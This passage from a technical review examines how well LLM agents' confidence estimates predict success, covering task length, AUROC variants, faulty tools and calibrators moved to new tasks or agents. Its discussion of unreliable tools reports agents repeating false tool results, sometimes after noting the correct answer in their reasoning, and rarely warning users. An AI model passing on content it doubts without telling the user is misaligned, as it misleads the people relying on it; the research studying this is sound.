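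GAIA's harder levels require more reasoning steps and more tools, so the levels don't separate difficulty from length. Gemini and Claude models also took far more actions on medium and hard tasks than on easy ones. The modest average decline is therefore some evidence that extra steps alone don't cause a lot of overconfidence. But GAIA tasks are much smaller than a two-day programming job, and the levels don't measure how long a task takes a person.

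The choice of benchmark seems to have mattered more than the difficulty level. Rabanser and colleagues also tested the models on τ-bench, where agents handle simulated customers' requests to change bookings or issue refunds. All the agents were severely overconfident there, with only modest improvement in newer Claude models, while the same models were noticeably better calibrated on GAIA. Wrong answer keys may explain part of the overconfidence on τ-bench. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, and calibration improved when Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

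### Why sorting runs by step count misleads

Comparing short runs with long ones does not isolate the effect of length, because the number of steps depends partly on how the run goes. An agent that finds the answer stops, while one that is stuck often keeps trying. On BrowseComp, one of Li and colleagues' models changed its line of search about 3 times per run on easy questions and almost 11 times on hard ones.

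Suppose an agent attempts one task many times, succeeds half the time and always estimates its chance of success at 50%. It is perfectly calibrated. Its successful runs take 10 steps, and its failed runs continue to the 40-step limit. Grouping the runs by length makes the agent look 50 percentage points underconfident on the short runs, which all succeed, and 50 points overconfident on the long runs, which all fail, even though the task is the same length in every run.

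Researchers can avoid this by grouping tasks by a measure known before the run, such as the time a human needs, the number of steps in a reference solution, or the average number of steps in other attempts.

The same problem can make an estimate look informative when it isn't. Some methods multiply an agent's confidence at each step to score the whole run. The product shrinks with every step, so long runs get low scores almost regardless of the confidence the agent stated. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* checks for this by replacing the stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1, or by scoring each run as 1 divided by its length. In the example above, scoring by 1 divided by length would give an AUROC of exactly 1. Random numbers would do almost as well, because the product of 40 of them is nearly always far smaller than the product of 10.

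### Later steps come mostly from failed runs

A related problem, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, is that the set of runs behind each step's calibration figure shrinks and changes as the step number grows. For example, only runs that last at least 30 steps have an estimate at step 30. Barkan and colleagues avoided this by carrying forward the last estimate from each finished run, but many analyses pool all the steps.

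One part of Hathidara's study found a large effect in an untrained model with 7 billion parameters, tested in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The model's average confidence was 0.48 both over the first three steps of its runs and over all steps, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.28 over the first three steps and 0.42 over all of them.

The average estimate stayed the same, but the mix of runs changed. About 20% of runs succeeded, but only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful runs, so failed runs must have been about four times as long on average. The ECE over all steps counts each long failure many times.

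Part of the increase in overconfidence is real, because a run still going at step 30 is less likely to succeed than one that has just started, and a calibrated agent would lower its estimate as the run continued. But both figures come from the same tasks, so the increase is not evidence about what happens on longer tasks.

The timing of the confidence estimate also matters for single questions. Barkan and colleagues note that Xu and colleagues and *Quantifying uncert-AInty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) both found many models more overconfident after answering than before. A study that collects estimates before short tasks and one that collects them after long tasks could therefore find different levels of overconfidence even if length had no effect.

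### Four ways of computing AUROC

Mixing these quantities also affects discrimination. Hathidara's evaluation protocol computes AUROC in four ways, which differ only in which steps they compare. Some invented runs show what each measure picks up. An agent attempts two tasks four times each:

| Task | Attempts | Outcome | Confidence at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Success | 0.90, 0.85 |
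| A | 1 | Failure | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 |
| B | 1 | Success | 0.50, 0.45 |
| B | 3 | Failure | 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 |

The agent's stated confidence is higher on A than on the harder B, and it drops by 0.05 with every step. But at any given step of a task, it is the same in successful and failed attempts, so it doesn't show whether a particular attempt is going well.

Pooled AUROC compares the confidence at every step of the successful runs with the confidence at every step of the failed runs. The 8 steps from successful runs and 16 from failed runs make 128 pairs. The step from the successful run has the higher confidence in 108 of them, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is 0.84. The agent has no foresight about individual attempts, even though this score makes its foresight look good.

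Between-task AUROC replaces each estimate with the agent's average confidence for that task. Steps from the same task then always tie, so only the ranking of tasks counts. In this example, the between-task AUROC is 0.75 because the agent is more confident on task A and does better on it.

Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and averages the results over tasks, so knowing which tasks are easier doesn't raise the score. It is still 0.75 here because the failed attempts contain later steps, where confidence is lower.

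Depth-matched within-task AUROC compares the agent's confidence in successful and failed attempts at the same task and step. Here every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Only this measure shows that the agent can't tell a good attempt from a bad one.

If the failed attempts ran for eight steps instead of four, with confidence still falling by 0.05 at each step, the pooled AUROC would rise to 0.89, while the depth-matched AUROC would stay at 0.5. An agent could therefore appear to predict its failures better on longer tasks just because it took longer to fail.

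#### How much the step number explains

Hathidara also includes a depth-only baseline, which gives every step a score equal to minus its step number. This ranks early steps above late ones and uses nothing the agent says. The table shows results over all steps for two untrained models in ALFWorld:

| Measure | 7B model's confidence | Step number alone | 14B model's confidence | Step number alone |
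|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Between-task | 0.88 | not reported | 0.74 | not reported |
| Within-task | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Depth-matched within-task | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

In the pooled comparison, a step counter predicted the outcome better than either model's confidence did. Both models' confidence still had some predictive value for individual attempts, with depth-matched scores above 0.5 (95% intervals of 0.57 to 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.57 to 0.67 for the larger one). However, the within-task measures can only use tasks with both a successful and a failed attempt, which were only about 20 of the 128.

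Looking only at the first three steps of each run removes most of the influence of the step number. On these steps, the depth-only baseline had a pooled AUROC of 0.50, while the models' confidence scored 0.69 and 0.72. Nearly all of this advantage came from separating easier tasks from harder ones. The between-task AUROC was 0.83 for both models, but the within-task AUROC was only 0.61 for the smaller model and 0.46 for the larger one.

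Hathidara's predictor that uses only the step number and output length had an AUROC of 0.79 in ALFWorld, 0.86 in TextWorld (a set of text adventure games) and 0.80 in WebShop (a simulated online shop). In the first two environments, the predictor matched or beat the agent's own confidence even after Hathidara had trained it to predict its outcomes. These recordings contained only one run per game, so Hathidara could not compute the within-task measures.

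An owner can still use the step number to predict failure. If most successful runs finish within 10 steps, a run that has reached step 40 will probably fail. But the owner can see the step number without asking the agent, so the agent's confidence is useful only if it adds information beyond the step number, and pooled AUROC doesn't show whether it does.

### An experiment that would isolate length

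None of the studies described so far groups agents' estimates by how long the tasks take humans, and none measures confidence as a task gets longer while the difficulty of each step stays the same. Such a study may exist elsewhere. Sinha and colleagues came close with their running-total task, which they could lengthen without making any addition harder, but they measured accuracy, not confidence.

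Whether length or difficulty causes an agent's overconfidence on a two-day job matters for testing, even though the estimate is too high either way. If overconfidence depends only on how often the agent succeeds, its owner could check its estimates on short, hard tasks, which are much cheaper to run. If length has a separate effect, the owner would need to use long tasks.

A task like Sinha and colleagues' could separate the two. Researchers would prepare harder steps that an agent gets right 93.3% of the time and easier ones that it gets right 98.6% of the time, then combine them into tasks of 10 and 50 steps. With independent steps and no repairs, the success rates would be:

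| | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harder steps | 50% | 3% |
| Easier steps | 87% | 50% |

In each row of the table, the longer task has equally difficult steps but a lower success rate, so an agent with constant confidence would be more overconfident on it without reacting to length at all. Comparing ten harder steps with fifty easier ones is more useful, because the agent succeeds on half the tasks of each kind. If it estimates a 0.7 chance of success for both, its overconfidence doesn't depend on length once the success rate is the same. If it estimates 0.6 for the ten harder steps and 0.8 for the fifty easier ones, it is probably judging the task by how easy a typical step looks and not allowing enough for the number of steps, as the compounding calculation would predict.

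Researchers would have to ask for the estimate before the first step, so that it comes at the same point in every run, and tell the agent how many steps the task has. With 400 runs of each kind, the difference between two success rates near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, small enough to detect a 20-point difference in the gap between confidence and success. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy can decline as runs go on, so researchers would need trial runs to adjust the steps until the two success rates matched. They should also ask for confidence the same way every time. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, average success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as the prompts asked agents for more information about their uncertainty.

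Another version could vary the number of steps while keeping the time a person would need the same. One group of agents would do each addition in a separate step, and another would have a tool that does five at once, letting it finish in a fifth as many steps. The tool might also make errors less likely, so the researchers would again have to match the success rates.

Researchers could test whether the result holds for real work by adding a confidence question to tasks that people have been timed on, such as METR's. They would use separate attempts at each task to measure its difficulty and the overconfidence gap, which would avoid the statistical artefact that Juslin and colleagues described. They could then compare short and long tasks that the agent completes equally often.

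However, tasks with middling success rates might be scarce, because an agent's repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks usually all have the same result. Many of the matched tasks would therefore be ones the agent nearly always completes, which leave little room for overconfidence, or ones it nearly always fails, where the gap nearly equals the estimate.

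## Experiments that change the agent's tools or surroundings

Researchers can test how an unfamiliar environment affects calibration by keeping the model the same and changing only its tools or the material those tools work on. Some of these experiments record the agents' confidence. Others record only whether the agents still succeed, which shows how far confidence would have to fall to stay calibrated, but not whether it falls that far.

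### Tools that fetch evidence and tools that check work

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan and colleagues (2026) studied how two types of tool affect agents' verbalized confidence. Evidence tools, such as web search, bring in outside information. Verification tools, such as code interpreters, run what the agent has written and return the result. Web search made agents severely overconfident, while code interpreters reduced miscalibration.

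Their explanation is that search results are noisy, whereas running code gives deterministic feedback. A web page can be relevant and well written but wrong, and nothing in the search result shows the error. The difference Li and colleagues found between command-line tasks and web searches fits this explanation, but such comparisons usually change the task as well as the tool.

Changing the search tool while keeping the questions the same avoids that problem. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) allows this by giving agents a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. One of its search tools, BM25, matches the words in a query. Another, Qwen3-Embed-4B, uses a neural network to compare meanings. Replacing BM25 with Qwen3-Embed-4B raised the accuracy of the model Qwen3-32B from 3.5% to 7.8%, but also raised its calibration error from 57% to 61%. With so few correct answers, nearly all of that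 error must be overconfidence. The better tool therefore seems to have raised the model's confidence more than its accuracy.

This result comes from only one model, which made fewer than one search per question on average, so it may not apply to long research tasks. Search also doesn't make every agent this overconfident. OpenAI's o3, searching with BM25, had a calibration error of 13% and an accuracy of 49%.

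*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) tested agents with translated documents. The best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 64.7% of questions correctly with the original documents, but 48.8% and 42.3% in two translated settings. Across agents using the same search tool, accuracy fell by roughly 16 to 23 points, and calibration error rose in both settings. If each agent's confidence had fallen as much as its chance of success, calibration error would have stayed about the same. Confidence most likely fell too little or not at all, but calibration error alone can't show which.

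#### Rewarding calibration as well as success

Xuan and colleagues tried to reduce overconfidence with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase the reward it receives. They compared several reward designs that combined accuracy with calibration.

Some simple algebra shows why a reward needs both. If the reward were just the negative Brier score, an agent could get the maximum by failing on purpose and stating a confidence of 0%. Adding one point for every correct answer removes that incentive. An agent that succeeds with probability p and states p then earns an average of

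p − p(1 − p) = p².

It earns more by succeeding more often, and it earns less if it states any number other than p.

Xuan and colleagues trained agents in a local environment and report that the improvement in calibration carried over to noisy web search and to mathematics. This is encouraging because both the tool's noise and the type of task changed. But an improvement over untrained agents doesn't mean that the confidence estimates were accurate enough to rely on, and Xuan and colleagues conclude that tool-using agents need calibration strategies specific to each domain. The result also doesn't show whether an untrained agent's estimates would stay accurate under the same changes.

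### When a tool returns false results

Some tool faults are easier for an agent to notice than others. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) places a program between the agent and its tools. The program sometimes replaces a tool's response with an error message and sometimes alters the response. An error message gives the agent a reason to lower its confidence, but an altered response that looks normal does so only if the agent compares it with something else it knows.

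Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models by altering the responses they received. In web searches, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor's name in place of the current one's. They put false claims into summaries written by a second agent. They also altered a code executor's output by multiplying or dividing every number by up to 2 and reversing the sign in half of the problems.

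The adoption rate in the table is how often the agent's final answer included the false content a tool had returned. The override rate is the adoption rate on tasks that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 55% | 68% | 56% |
| Second agent | 29% | 40% | 27% |
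| Code executor | 85% | 36% | 34% |

The override rates show how wrong an old success estimate could become. Suppose an owner knows that an agent can solve a set of arithmetic problems on its own and estimates its success rate at 95%. If the agent then uses a faulty code executor and repeats the executor's false answer on 34% of the problems, it can get at most 66% right.

These results also show a limit of verification tools, since a code interpreter can only correct an agent's confidence if its output is right. The four GPT models in the main test answered 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems correctly on their own, yet they gave the executor's false answer on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve. They adopted these wrong numbers much more often when a tool call returned them than when a user supplied them. The models seem to trust a result because it comes from an executor, which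 is reasonable when the executor works.

More capable models had the same weakness. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the plausible false search results about half the time, with override rates of 33% to 40%. When six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation, their average accuracy fell from over 98% with working tools to between 20% and 26% when both tools were corrupted.

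Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of doubt. Agents often made more tool calls when the tools returned false results, and some questioned a result or even wrote the correct answer in their reasoning. They still passed on the false content and rarely warned the user. This suggests that a program monitoring the tool calls and reasoning could detect problems that aren't evident from the final answer, though it doesn't show how confident the agents would have said they were.

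*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) also compares agents given persistently misleading feedback with agents that go through the same loop but receive no useful information from the tool. The misled agents did worse. A calibrated agent should therefore be less confident with a bad enough tool than with no tool at all. An agent whose confidence rises whenever a tool returns something would become more confident instead.

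### Renamed tools, new interfaces and different scaffolds

A tool can also change without returning anything false. Rabanser and colleagues define environment robustness as how well an agent copes with changes that keep the meaning the same, such as renamed parameters, reordered fields or a different date format. They define fault robustness in the same way for timeouts and malformed responses. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives the formula for such scores:

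robustness = accuracy after the change ÷ accuracy before it, with a maximum of 1.

The robustness score doesn't take confidence into account. If an agent's accuracy falls from 75% to 60%, its robustness is 0.8 whether its average confidence also falls to 60% or stays at 75%. Because the score is capped at 1, an agent whose accuracy rises from 60% to 75% gets a perfect score even if its average confidence stays at 60%, which is now 15 points too low.

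*Defining AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that announces graduates' names from a table. If someone reorders the table's columns, a fragile agent may read out surnames first. No tool fails and no error message appears, so the agent would have little reason to become less confident.

The effects of changing the scaffold are harder to interpret because a scaffold combines many parts. *ReliabilityBench* runs agents in two scaffolds, ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, and Reflexion, which also has the agent criticize its earlier attempts, but it measures success rather than calibration. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) records both accuracy and calibration error. Its agent has separate tools for searching, reading the list of results and opening a document, while the comparison agents have one tool that returns the top five results. The comparison agents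 also use several models and search methods, so a difference in calibration could not be attributed to the tools alone.

Some evidence suggests that confidence estimates can stay reliable when an agent uses a new tool. *MICE for CATs* (2025) estimates whether a model has written a tool call correctly. According to *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), the method decodes a provisional output from each of the model's layers, measures how similar each one is to the final output, and gives these similarities and the model's own probability to a classifier. The experiments used 50 programming interfaces and three Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. *MICE for CATs* reports that the estimates generalized to tools for which the classifier had seen no examples. But a correct call to a search engine can still return a false answer, so a reliable estimate of whether the call is correct is not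 a reliable estimate of whether the whole run will succeed.

### A lower success rate or a misleading signal

When an agent's success rate falls after a tool change, its owner needs to know whether the same signals still indicate the same chance of success. The invented counts below show two ways the rate could fall from 50% to 20%. The agent has 200 runs with each tool and gives every run a confidence of either 0.8 or 0.2. With the old tool, 80% of the runs given 0.8 succeed, as do 20% of those given 0.2.

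| Confidence | Old tool | Limited tool | Misleading tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 successes, 20 failures | 32 successes, 32 failures | 32 successes, 96 failures |
| 0.2 | 20 successes, 80 failures | 8 successes, 128 failures | 8 successes, 64 failures |

The limited tool lacks functions that many tasks need, but failed runs still show the usual signs of trouble. As before, 80% of successes and 20% of failures have a confidence of 0.8. Only the base rate of success has changed, so the odds correction for prior shift works. It lowers 0.8 to 0.50 and 0.2 to 0.06, which match the new success rates of runs at those two confidence levels.

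The misleading tool returns plausible false results, which makes many failures look like successes. The share of failures with a confidence of 0.8 triples to 60%, and the AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The odds correction would again give confidences of 0.50 and 0.06, but the true success rates are 25% and 11%.

Average confidence also differs. It starts at 0.50, falls to 0.39 with the limited tool, and rises to 0.58 with the misleading one. When only the base rate changes, average confidence changes by

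(average in successes − average in failures) × change in success rate.

Here average confidence is 0.68 on successes and 0.32 on failures, so a 30-point fall in the success rate lowers overall confidence by only 11 points. Confidence can therefore fall with the success rate and still be much too high. If confidence rises while the success rate falls, the signals must have changed. Confidence that stays about the same is harder to interpret. If average confidence on successes and failures differs by only 5 points, the same 30-point fall would lower overall confidence by 1.5 points, which would be easy to miss.

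An agent that notices its new tool is bad may lower its estimates by the right amount and need no correction, so the owner should first check whether the success rate at each confidence level is still right. If it isn't, the owner can compare the new failures with earlier failures, and the new successes with earlier successes, to see whether an odds correction is enough. A random sample of 50 outcomes would contain about 40 failures, enough to distinguish a share of 20% from one of 60%, but only about 10 successes, so a change among the successes would be harder to detect.

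In an experiment with mathematics tools, a signal's meaning changed in this way, although the signal was the agent's behaviour rather than its confidence. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 problems and secretly replaced at most one tool result per run with a plausible false one. When the models had no prompt or tool for checking, their accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for Haiku and 81% for Sonnet.

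In two other versions, the agent could call a verifier if it wanted to. When the tools were sound, only 2 of 121 graded runs in these versions failed. These are the runs that received a false result, where a check means that the agent repeated the calculation, tried another method or called the verifier:

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent made a check | 76 | 2 |
| Agent made no check | 12 | 19 |

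When the tools worked correctly, almost every run succeeded, so the absence of a check could hardly have signaled failure. After a false tool result, only 39% of runs without a check succeeded. A calibrator fitted on runs with working tools would have had too few failures to learn that a missing check can predict failure. The counts don't prove that checking caused the difference, since agents may have checked mainly when the error was obvious. Some agents also just repeated the call, and the second result was always genuine.

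In a further version, the software made every agent review its work before giving a final answer. All 55 graded runs in which a tool returned a false result then succeeded, so an estimate near 100% based on runs with sound tools would again have been right without recalibration. But the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, and the fault never lasted more than one call. A persistent fault in a tool the agent needs would be a much harder test.

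## Calibrators applied to tasks and agents they were not fitted on

An owner who doesn't trust an agent's stated confidence can fit a calibrator on recorded runs. The calibrator can use signals the agent never mentions, such as low token probabilities early in a run. But it learns how those signals relate to success in one collection of runs, and the owner usually wants estimates for runs of another kind. Zhang and colleagues tested calibrators on new tasks with the same model, and Cao tested an outcome predictor on new agents doing the same tasks.

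### How Holistic Trajectory Calibration works

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, starts with the logarithms of the token probabilities from every step of a run. It therefore works only with models whose providers release these numbers, which at the time ruled out Anthropic's Claude models. The method then condenses each run, however long, into 48 features of four types:

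| Type | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | Change in average token confidence from the first step to the last; largest fall between two steps |
| Position | 14 | Average token confidence in the first step; the same in the last step |
| Stability | 10 | How much token confidence varies within a step, averaged over the run |
| Structure | 5 | Number of steps; average number of tokens per step |

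Suppose a run has three steps with average token confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90. The dynamics features include an overall change of −0.05, a largest rise of 0.10 and a largest fall of −0.15. The position features include the first and last values, 0.95 and 0.90. An average over the whole run, about 0.88, would not show the dip in the middle.

A logistic regression produces the estimate by multiplying each feature by a fitted weight, adding the results and a constant, and converting the sum from log-odds to a probability. One version keeps all 48 features and penalizes large weights. The reduced version uses a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, which left 5 to 23 features on average, depending on the tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model because runs are expensive to collect. In their tests on a few hundred runs, neural networks overfitted and gave less stable results.

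Fitting a calibrator also brings its average estimate close to the success rate of the runs it was fitted on. That base rate remains built into the calibrator when it is applied to other tasks or agents.

### From one question set to another

The experiments used 500 questions from each of six benchmarks, plus 448 from GPQA and 165 from GAIA. The agent wrote short Python programs to call tools such as web search. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the agent's answers, and its grades matched those of human experts 90–95% of the time. For each pair of benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues fitted a calibrator on the first and applied it unchanged to the second, then compared it with a calibrator fitted on the second.

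The table gives results for the reduced version with GPT-4.1. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, StrategyQA questions are yes-or-no questions that require reasoning steps the question doesn't state, and MMLU-Pro consists of difficult exam questions.

| Fitted on → used on | ECE | ECE if fitted directly | AUROC | AUROC if fitted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
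| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro → Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

On HotpotQA, the calibrator fitted on SimpleQA did as well as one fitted on HotpotQA. Its ECE was slightly lower, but the difference means little because the directly fitted calibrator's ECE varied by about 0.011 between repetitions. On GPQA, the SimpleQA calibrator had three times the error of a directly fitted one and ranked runs less well.

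Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the features of the runs. In a two-dimensional plot, runs on SimpleQA and HotpotQA overlap, while runs on GPQA lie apart. But closeness in the plot doesn't always mean a small error. Runs on MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam lie close together, yet that pair has the largest error in the table.

#### Lost level and lost ranking

The two failures need different remedies. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibrator from MMLU-Pro ranked runs exactly as well as the one fitted directly on that benchmark, but its estimates were about 50 percentage points too high. Shifting all its log-odds down by the same amount would remove most of the error. On GPQA, a shift would bring the average estimate closer to the actual success rate but couldn't restore the calibrator's ability to rank runs.

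On Humanity's Last Exam, the Brier score rose from 0.090 with direct fitting to 0.349 with transfer. Squared ECE, a lower limit on the calibration part of the Brier score, accounts for about 98% of that rise. On GPQA, the score rose from 0.213 to 0.330, with squared ECE accounting for about 70% of the rise. The rest probably comes mostly from the poorer ranking.

Keeping the ranking is of little use when the ranking was weak to begin with. Even the calibrator fitted directly on Humanity's Last Exam has an AUROC of 0.64, which is not far above chance. In one example, the agent gave a wrong frequency for the last note of a German folk song. The average token confidence of its last step was 0.973, and the fitted calibrator lowered this to 0.052. That is a big improvement, but the agent failed nearly all the questions in this set, so a constant confidence of 0.10 would also have been suitably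 low for this answer.

#### What the base rates can explain

The Brier scores give approximate success rates. If a calibrator has little calibration error and ranks weakly, its Brier score is close to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. On Humanity's Last Exam, the directly fitted calibrator's score of 0.090, less its small calibration error, gives a p of about 10% or about 90%. The agent was severely overconfident on these questions, so only the lower value fits. The same calculation gives about 85% for MMLU-Pro.

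If the transferred estimates were too high throughout, their average on Humanity's Last Exam was about 0.10 + 0.504, or 0.60. The measured Brier score of 0.349 supports this, since a nearly constant estimate of 0.60 would score about 0.504² + 0.09 = 0.344.

If only the success rate had changed, from 85% to 10%, the error would have been even larger. On MMLU-Pro, the calibrator's average estimate is only about 11 points higher for successes than for failures, so the overall average would have fallen only from 0.85 to about 0.76, about 66 points above the success rate. The change in success rate was therefore large enough to explain the whole error. But the signals also changed, which lowered the average estimate to 0.60, and the AUROC fell from 0.75 on MMLU-Pro to 0.64.

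Those changes make the odds correction overshoot. Going from 85% to 10% gives an r of about 0.02, which turns an estimate of 60% into 3%, well below the true 10%. The estimates had already fallen on the harder questions, so the full correction counts part of the difficulty twice. The right factor was about 0.07, but the owner could find it only by checking some outcomes.

Other calibrators had lower calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam. The one fitted on HotpotQA, where the agent succeeded about 70% of the time, had an ECE of only 0.129. Its average estimate on the exam must have been close to 0.23, and its AUROC was 0.645, the same as the MMLU-Pro calibrator's. A large fall in the success rate therefore doesn't always ruin calibration. The effect depends on which signals the calibrator uses and whether they change with difficulty. I don't see how an owner could have known which of the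 two calibrators to choose from their results on their own source sets.

#### All 56 transfers

The complete results cover all 56 transfers between the eight benchmarks. The reduced calibrators had an average ECE of 0.24, more than three times the 0.07 from direct fitting. The average AUROC fell only from 0.72 to 0.66, so the ranking kept about three quarters of its advantage over chance.

The pattern is clearer when the benchmarks are divided by estimated success rate. The agent succeeded on roughly 70% to 90% of the questions in SimpleQA, HotpotQA, StrategyQA, MATH500 (competition mathematics) and MMLU-Pro. It succeeded on about 40% in GPQA and GAIA and 10% in Humanity's Last Exam. These are the average ECEs for transfers within and between the two groups:

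| | Used on an easier set | Used on a harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on an easier set | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Fitted on a harder set | 0.39 | 0.24 |

Only 12 of the 56 transfers had an ECE below 0.10, and all 12 were between two easier sets. Transfers from harder to easier sets did worst, and their estimates were mostly too low. A calibrator fitted on Humanity's Last Exam had an ECE of 0.748 on MATH500 because it predicted that nearly every run would fail, and most succeeded. An owner who fitted a calibrator on hard tasks to be safe would get estimates far too low for routine work.

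Zhang and colleagues suggest that answer format also matters. They point to the good transfer from MMLU-Pro to StrategyQA, which both call for short answers from a few options. But success rates on the two sets were also nearly equal, at about 85% and 83%, so either similarity could explain the good transfer.

Similar success rates can also make a poor calibrator look good if only ECE is reported. On GAIA, a calibrator fitted on GPQA had an ECE of 0.134, slightly better than the 0.142 for one fitted on GAIA itself. Its average confidence was roughly right because the agent succeeded about equally often on both sets. But its scores barely separated successful runs from failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.537 compared with 0.686 for the calibrator fitted on GAIA.

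In the transfers with GPT-4.1, using all 48 features did not improve on the reduced version. Both had an average ECE of 0.24, and the full version had a lower average AUROC, 0.63 instead of 0.66. When applied to MATH500, the full calibrator fitted on SimpleQA ranked runs slightly worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues prove that using information from the whole run, rather than only the last step's confidence, can't increase the lowest achievable Brier score. But the proof concerns the best possible predictor for one population and does not cover a calibrator fitted on one population and used on another.

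Whether a calibrator transfers well between two tasks also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, the calibrator fitted on SimpleQA transferred fairly well to GPQA, with an ECE of 0.110, but badly to MATH500, with an ECE of 0.476. With GPT-4.1, it did worse on GPQA (0.304) than on MATH500 (0.081). GPT-4o's AUROC on MATH500 was 0.776, so the confidence scores were again still useful for ranking answers, even though their values were poorly calibrated.

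### Features that grow with the length of a run

Seven of the eight benchmarks consist of self-contained questions. Only GAIA requires long planning with several tools, and even its tasks are fairly small. The transfer results are therefore better evidence about changes in subject and difficulty than about changes in task length.

The feature formulas suggest another problem on longer runs. One feature is the number of steps divided by ten, so it rises from 0.4 on a 4-step run to 6 on a 60-step run. If a calibrator fitted on runs of about 4 steps gives this feature a weight of −1, that rise divides the odds of success by about 270, and an estimate that would have been 0.80 becomes 0.015. With a weight of +1, it would become 0.999. A weight that fits the small differences between short runs well might still give absurd estimates on long ones, because logistic regression applies the same weight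 at every run length.

Another feature measures how evenly confidence is spread over the tokens in a step. Zhang and colleagues call it attention entropy, though it doesn't involve the model's attention. If a step has n equally confident tokens, the entropy is ln n, whatever their confidence, so it is 6.0 for 400 tokens and 8.3 for 4,000. An agent that wrote more in each step would get a different score even if it were just as confident in every token. Averaged over a run, this feature ranked among the five most important more often than any other.

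A developer could limit such effects by capping the features at the largest values in the source runs, or by having the calibrator withhold estimates outside that range. Either change would prevent the calibrator from extrapolating without warning, but the developer still wouldn't know the success rate on long runs.

### An outcome predictor applied to new coding agents

Cao instead tested whether a predictor transfers to an agent it was not fitted on. Ten coding agents had attempted the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, giving 4,989 usable runs. Cao left out one agent at a time, fitted a predictor on the other nine, and applied it to the runs of the agent left out. Cao's study is a single-author preprint, while Zhang and colleagues presented their work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

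The predictor uses only the log of an unfinished run, so it needs neither token probabilities nor a statement of confidence from the agent. Of its 435 features, 115 describe the agent's actions and the feedback from its tools, and the other 320 summarize the words in the task description, the actions and the feedback. Two sets of decision trees estimate the chances of success and failure. Cao took this design from an earlier system, EarlyEval, which ends runs early to make testing cheaper.

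The predictor stopped 2,822 runs at an estimate of at least 0.95 and left the other 2,167 without a prediction. Calibration was measured only on the stopped runs:

| | Success predictions | Failure predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs stopped | 2,465 | 357 |
| Average estimate | 0.966 | 0.961 |
| Share correct | 94.6% | 85.4% |
| Gap | 0.019 | 0.106 |
| Gap after correction with the true base rate | 0.017 | 0.042 |

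Overall, the success predictions were nearly as reliable as the estimates implied. The failure predictions, which matter more to an owner who wants to end hopeless runs, were less reliable. About one in seven of the runs stopped because of them would have succeeded.

Stopping at the first estimate above 0.95 may explain some of the overconfidence. An estimate that fluctuates around 0.93 is likely to cross the threshold eventually, and the run then ends when the estimate is unusually high. This could also happen with an agent the calibrator was fitted on, so the gaps don't measure the effect of transfer alone.

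#### Why correcting the base rate helped so little

The correction seems to remove more than half of the gap in failure predictions only because of one agent, Gemini 3 Pro. All of its test runs counted as successes, so all 25 failure predictions about it were wrong. Given that an agent never fails, the correction lowers every failure estimate for it to zero, which is right by definition. For the other nine agents together, the gap was already 0.042 before correction, and the correction did not reduce it.

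Gemini 3 Pro's perfect success rate is suspicious because OpenAI's engineers found many SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests reject correct work. Faulty records in the public collection of runs could explain it. Cao excluded Gemini 3 Pro when counting large gaps.

Gaps above 0.10 remained for three other agents:

| Agent and type of prediction | Runs stopped | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
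| GPT-5 mini, success | 235 | 0.186 | 0.142 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, failure | 61 | 0.115 | 0.111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, failure | 41 | 0.111 | 0.105 |

The predictor stopped 235 of GPT-5 mini's runs as successes, but only 184 of them (78%) succeeded. The other 51 made up more than a third of all false success predictions across the ten agents.

The correction is too weak here because estimates near 100% have such high odds that even a large change in the base rate moves them by only a few points. GPT-5 mini's average estimate was about 97%, or odds of 32 to 1. The correction lowered it to about 92.5%, equivalent to multiplying the odds by 0.4. Reaching the true 78% would have required a factor of about 0.11.

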